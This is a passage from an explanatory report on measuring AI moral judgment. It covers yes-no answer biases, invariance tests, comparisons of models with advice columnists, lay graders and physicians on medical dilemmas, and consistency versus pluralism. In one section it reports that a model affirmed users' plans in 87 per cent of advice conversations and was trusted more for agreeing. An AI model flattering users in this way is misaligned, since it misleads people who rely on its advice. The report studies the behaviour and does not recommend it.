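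Some newer models have the opposite problem. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly coherent on the ordinary yes-or-no questions (−0.08). With neutral labels, it strongly tended to agree with whatever the question proposed (+0.42). A bias against the word "yes" had presumably cancelled out this tendency on the ordinary questions. More reasoning reduced the tendency to +0.22. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern. A developer who only reversed the question would have ranked Luna among the best models and missed its largest bias. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind at its highest reasoning setting, so recent models can avoid the problem.

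Huang then asked the models to state a decision in their own words and used two other models to classify it. The models committed to a decision in 97.5 per cent of answers, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of those they both scored. The decisions also correlated with the models' separate ratings of each option, typically at 0.87. Much of the yes-no bias therefore comes from how researchers collect the answer, and it need not mean that the model has no settled view. The bias is still a practical problem wherever software relies on a one-word answer, such as a hospital program that asks whether the model opposes a treatment plan and records only "yes" or "no".

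The biases in Huang's tests were largest where a model rated the two options about equally, and nearly vanished where it clearly preferred one. A developer could therefore make almost any model look stable by choosing dilemmas where the model clearly prefers one option. A fair comparison needs dilemmas where each model rates the options about equally.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

To run an invariance test, the tester must decide which features are irrelevant, and that is itself a moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual". They removed stories about events such as a death in the family because grief could excuse someone from an ordinary duty. A tester with a stricter view of duty might have kept those stories, and a more lenient one might have removed others.

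Even careful researchers can misjudge whether a detail is morally relevant. One of the surface edits in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a dispute about body image. These details could easily affect how a reader understands a hurtful comment. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict, but an edit can do that and still remove a relevant detail.

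A change that is irrelevant in itself may also carry information. If the doctor mentions the daughter's objection only at the end of a long conversation, the model might reasonably infer that the doctor now thinks it important. A third-person story may sound like a neutral report, while a first-person one comes from someone with an interest in the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their retellings can subtly alter how responsible or distant a person seems. They also found that adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, which may be a bias against people who defend themselves or a sensible suspicion of them.

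The user's opinion is even harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. If moral truth depends on a person's own commitments, as some theories hold, then the user's views help determine which answer is right for that user. A model that shifts its verdict towards the user's opinion may then be responding to relevant information, but only if the opinion reveals the user's values. This defence does not apply when a doctor asks about a patient, because the doctor's own leanings should not determine the patient's treatment.

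Some supposed biases are disputed moral positions. Cheung and colleagues found that models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, and counted this as a bias, but many people believe causing harm is worse than allowing it. In the ventilator case, a tester might treat withdrawing the machine and never starting it as equivalent, and mark a model down for judging them differently. A doctor who thinks the two differ morally would say the model's verdicts reflected a real difference that the tester had missed.

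The objection is much weaker against other changes. No serious moral theory gives weight to whether an option is labeled A or 1. People who disagree about whether to withdraw the ventilator can still agree that the day of the week should not decide it, so invariance tests can work without an answer key. They still need some moral agreement, but far less than a test that scores the verdict.

When people dispute whether a feature is morally relevant, a tester can report a conditional result. For example, the model's verdicts are badly grounded if withdrawing and withholding treatment are morally equivalent. Readers who reject the condition can then ignore the result. Asking the model in a separate conversation whether the feature should matter may also help. If its answer is that the order of the facts is irrelevant, but its verdict changes when the order changes, the verdict is inconsistent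 with that answer as well as with the tester's standard.

A shared prejudice can still distort the test. The four advisers who thought a disabled life not worth prolonging would put disability in the right-hand column of the table, among the facts that should count towards withdrawal. They would then mark a model down as too rigid if adding a disability to the case didn't change its recommendation.

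## Comparing AI moral judgment with human experts and panels

A language model can pass every invariance test and still hold values that few people share, because these tests only compare the model's answers with one another. Researchers also compare models with people, studying whose advice people prefer, whose reasoning graders rate higher without being told who wrote it, and whether a model's values fall within the range found among professionals. These comparisons measure different things, so a model may do well on one and badly on another.

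### Whose advice people prefer

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas without being told that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. In another of the team's experiments, 501 American adults rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5 slightly higher than those written by other participants.

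GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using twenty dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 also received one of Appiah's replies as an example of the style to imitate. Raters who did not know the sources chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57 per cent of the time. The share was 59.6 per cent among people recruited online, 51.3 per cent among business students and 55.5 per cent among scholars and clergy with expertise in ethics. Only 11 experts made the comparison, so their slight preference could be due to chance.

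In a larger experiment with 642 people, the preference depended on what they knew about the source. Before reading any advice, people wanted an AI's advice in only 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. Others read both replies with the sources labelled and found GPT-4's more useful in 46.8 per cent. When the researchers hid the labels, the figure rose to 53.7 per cent. The replies were the same both times, so the labels alone account for the difference of about 7 percentage points. The increase from 27.4 per cent is harder to interpret, because the question changed from whose advice people wanted to which reply was more useful.

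Style can also affect ratings. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could partly explain its higher ratings, according to The Decoder. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar claim about an experiment in which GPT-4 outscored undergraduates. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch says that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that the advice is good. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time.

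People may not notice that an adviser is always wrong unless they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model with a record of correct advice persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one with a record of wrong advice 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive.

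Someone who asks for advice on a hard moral question also gets no feedback on whether the advice was right. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that people often got wrong, and most people would notice if an adviser was always wrong about easy moral questions. But in a case like the ventilator decision, trust in an adviser is weak evidence that the advice is good.

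People may also trust an adviser for agreeing with them. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. The AI affirmed what participants planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable tended to find it less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI.

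The higher ratings did not lead to different behaviour. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance. People also do not prefer AI advice on every subject. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, including overall quality.

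### Whose reasoning graders rate higher

Asking graders about particular skills gives more information than asking which advice they prefer. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with people on five skills. Both groups read short moral scenarios, listed the features that mattered, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Graders recruited online then compared two sets of answers at a time and chose the better one for each skill. The grading questions called both people and models "participants".

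The first experiment compared the models with members of the public on 12 scenarios from published research. The second used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished everyday stories. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. A version of the ventilator case written this way might mention the friend's report between the visiting hours and the daughter's train journey.

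| Skill | Models rated above the public, published scenarios | Models rated above the public, new scenarios | Models rated below the public, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 6 |
| Weighting them | 3 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 |
| Explaining why they matter | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising missing information | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 |

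The table counts only statistically significant differences. In the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public on any skill.

The differences were moderate. Kilov and colleagues scored each model relative to the public's answers, and the formula used in the kidney study converts these scores into the probability that graders would choose the model's answer over a person's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 (about 53 per cent) for identifying relevant features in the published scenarios and −0.35 (about 41 per cent) in the new ones.

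Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate models' moral reasoning because the tests present the relevant features too clearly. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in other ways. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and the new scenarios came with new human respondents and graders. Giving models the same scenarios with and without the irrelevant details would show how much the details matter. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging what current models can do.

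In each experiment, 22 members of the public each answered three scenarios. The researchers used the best human answer to each scenario but the models' first answers. The human answers were therefore better than typical ones, so a model that lost to them might still have beaten the average person.

The second experiment also included 12 professional philosophers, and the researchers again used the best answer to each scenario. Graders did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the public's on any skill. The philosophers may have reasoned no better about these everyday problems, or the graders, who were also members of the public, may have failed to recognise better reasoning.

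The graders often disagreed, too. For a typical pair of answers, 72 to 73 per cent of them chose the more popular one, compared with the 61 to 64 per cent that random choices would produce with roughly 9 to 12 graders per pair.

### Fifty dilemmas, twenty physicians and twelve models

Graders can prefer a model's reasoning without noticing that it always favours the same values. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patterns by comparing the decisions of 12 models and 20 physicians in 50 medical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. The law permits either course.

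Each physician chose one of two options in every case. The models, among the leading ones in January 2026, answered each case ten times. The physicians' agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.236. Like the earlier calculation for ECQAT, this statistic corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 if everyone agrees in every case and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. If physicians choose the two options about equally often, chance agreement is 50 per cent, and a kappa of 0.236 means that two physicians agreed in about 62 per cent of cases (0.5 + 0.236 × 0.5 = 0.618). In 21 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70 per cent of the physicians' votes.

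Chandak and colleagues chose cases with no widely accepted answer, so physicians may agree much more in ordinary practice. In Mugu (2025), *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, five physicians answered 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. Some of these questions were much easier than Chandak and colleagues' cases, such as whether a surgeon may perform a non-urgent operation on a nine-year-old whose teacher has brought her to hospital.

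The models rarely changed their answers when a case was repeated. Eleven of the twelve gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Their answers changed no more often in cases that divided the physicians than in other cases. The researchers also tested three models by rewording the morally important sentences. On average, fewer than 9 per cent of answers then differed from a model's usual answer, compared with 3 per cent when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the moral content of a sentence, for example by changing which treatment the patient preferred, raised the figure to 23 per cent.

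### How choices reveal a model's priorities

To work out which values lay behind these choices, Chandak and colleagues labelled each option on the four principles of clinical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The label was +1 if the option promoted the principle, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it was neutral. The difference between the two options' labels measures how far a choice favours each principle.

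In the ventilator case, suppose that withdrawing treatment promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while continuing does the opposite. Withdrawal then scores 1 − (−1) = 2 for autonomy and −1 − 1 = −2 for beneficence. If the other principles are neutral, the probability p that a judge chooses withdrawal depends on the weights w that the judge gives to the two principles:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × w(autonomy) − 2 × w(beneficence)

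A judge who gives both principles the same weight has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either option. One case reveals little about the weights, so a computer finds the four weights that best fit a judge's choices in all 50 cases. The researchers then convert them into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of a principle = e^(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same expression for all four principles)

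They chose the number 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision-makers. The shares for the physicians as a group and some of the models were:

| Judge | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians as a group | 44.4% | 29.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
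| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

These shares can exaggerate differences. The table implies that, in cases with the same labels as the ventilator case, physicians would choose withdrawal about 55 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 22 per cent. That gap is large, but smaller than autonomy shares of 44.4 and 6.1 per cent might suggest. Equal shares don't necessarily show careful balancing either. A judge who tossed a coin in every case would tend to have weights near zero, and so appear to give each principle about 25 per cent.

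Chandak and colleagues then measured how far each model's shares were from those of the physicians as a group, and compared this with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight models were clearly within the physicians' range and one, Kimi K2, was on its edge. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro, which gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent of the weight, were outside it.

The result is less reassuring for the other models than it sounds. Eight of the twelve models gave autonomy a share below 20.1 per cent, the lowest of any physician. Four of these eight still passed the test and a fifth, Kimi K2, came close, because the test measures overall distance from the group regardless of direction. One physician gave autonomy 81 per cent, so a model could be just as far from the group on the low side, where there were no physicians, and still pass. Each physician also answered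 each case only once, which makes the individual estimates uncertain and probably widens the range.

GPT-5.2 was among the most consistent models, so a noise audit would have found very little occasion noise in its answers. Yet its priorities were further from the physicians' than any other model's. Consistency therefore cannot show that a model's priorities are acceptable. The comparison does not prove GPT-5.2 wrong, however, since some people believe that a doctor should put a patient's medical interests first.

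The labels and the format also affect the result. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases and proposed the labels, which physicians then checked, and another reviewer might label some options differently. The method assumes a judge gives a principle the same weight in every case, but a good adviser might give autonomy less weight when a confused patient refuses treatment than when a clear-headed one does.

A model's answers may also differ between direct questions and conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how much of the £97 to donate, its answer was the full amount in all 20 trials. When it suggested an amount to participants in conversation, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A hospital that tested only a model's direct decisions might therefore learn little about the advice patients would get from the model.

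### Professional consensus as a standard

Comparing models with physicians is useful because patients already rely on physicians' judgment and physicians have seen how treatment affects people. If a model gives patients' wishes far less weight than any of 20 physicians does, a hospital has good reason to ask the developer for an explanation before using the model. The hospital can make this comparison without knowing which decisions are right.

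But a model can also differ from professionals because the professionals are wrong. A model that didn't share the four advisers' prejudice would look like the outlier. Chandak's physicians were 20 unpaid volunteers, mostly from North American academic hospitals, and the cases reflect Western medical ethics. Patients or physicians elsewhere might have different priorities. Patients have a particularly strong claim to be heard on how much their own wishes should count.

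The average of a professional group may represent few of its members. Only one of the 20 physicians had an autonomy share within five percentage points of the group's 44.4 per cent. If several sets of priorities are defensible, a model closer to the average is not necessarily better than one further away. The comparison is easier to defend as a way to identify models whose priorities no physician shares than as a way to rank models by their distance from the average.

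Comparing models with a panel also becomes less informative if developers train or instruct the models to match the panel. Mugu's team compared three models with the majority view of their five physicians, then revised the instructions and questions until agreement stopped improving. The models matched the majority on 22 to 27 of the 44 questions before the revisions and on 38 to 40 afterwards. In the case of the nine-year-old, Gemini's first answer was to approve the operation because it would help her. After the researchers changed the question to be about consent, its answer was that her guardians had to agree.

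That was a real improvement, but the new question also included a hint about the issue Gemini had missed. Mugu's team measured the gains on the same questions they had used to make the changes, so the results don't show whether the models would do better on new cases. When physicians disagree on a question, the same process would teach a model the majority's opinion, whether or not the majority was right.

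*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on value pluralism to propose testing whether a model meets structural conditions for moral competence, instead of comparing it with a human baseline. This avoids treating one group's priorities as correct. But a hospital would still want to know if a model with coherent priorities gave patients' wishes almost no weight, and it could learn how unusual that is only by comparing the model with people.

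### One answer for everyone or a range of views

If reasonable physicians disagree, a model that always gives the same answer hides their disagreement from patients. Chandak and colleagues use three terms from Taylor Sorensen and colleagues for ways in which a model could reflect a variety of views:

- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers vary in the same proportions as people's. If 55 per cent of physicians would withdraw treatment, the model recommends withdrawal 55 per cent of the time.
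- **Overton pluralism:** the model sets out the range of reasonable answers.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts a particular set of values when someone asks it to.

The best argument for giving everyone the same answer is fairness, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on a random choice, just as an offender's sentence shouldn't depend on the judge. Varying the answers at random also doesn't match patients with their own values. Suppose 60 of 100 patients want doctors to put their stated wishes first, and 40 want doctors to put medical benefit first. A model that always puts wishes first suits 60 patients. One that randomly puts wishes first 60 per cent of the time and benefit first the rest of the time suits only 52 on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). Asking the patients what they want could suit nearly all of them.

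However, a consistent model repeats its mistakes. If it wrongly puts medical benefit ahead of patients' wishes, it can do so in every similar case. Physicians with different values make different mistakes. A patient who dislikes one physician's advice can seek a second opinion, whereas asking the same model again will usually produce the same recommendation. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture".

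Variety among models does not remove the risk, because a patient will usually encounter only the model the hospital has chosen, even though the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. An update can also change the advice for everyone at once. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

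Explaining several reasonable options could protect patients from one model's priorities without leaving their treatment to chance. The models in Chandak's study already did part of this. On average, their answers mentioned 86 per cent of the principles at stake, counting both sides equally, but gave more attention to those that supported their recommendation. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some critics of AI moral advisers would go further and have the advisers encourage people to reflect instead of telling them what is right.

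This works best when the patient can take part in the decision. The man on the ventilator cannot, and his doctors would still have to choose from the list of options. Adapting the advice to his values would be better if anyone knew them, but his daughter and his friend disagree about what he would want. A model that adapted to its user might give each of them a different recommendation. Chandak and colleagues also cite evidence that developers still have limited ability to steer models towards particular values.

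A hospital could instead consult several models with different priorities. If it reported only the majority recommendation, patients would still get one answer and might not learn that the models' recommendations differed. The hospital could tell them more by reporting that eight models recommended withdrawing treatment and four recommended continuing it. But the hospital would have to choose the models, and replacing a few could reverse the majority.

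Any attempt to reflect a range of views also needs limits. If one in five advisers would withdraw treatment from patients because the patients are poor, a model should not recommend this for one patient in five, or present it as a reasonable option. A survey can show how common a view is, but someone still has to decide whether that view is acceptable.
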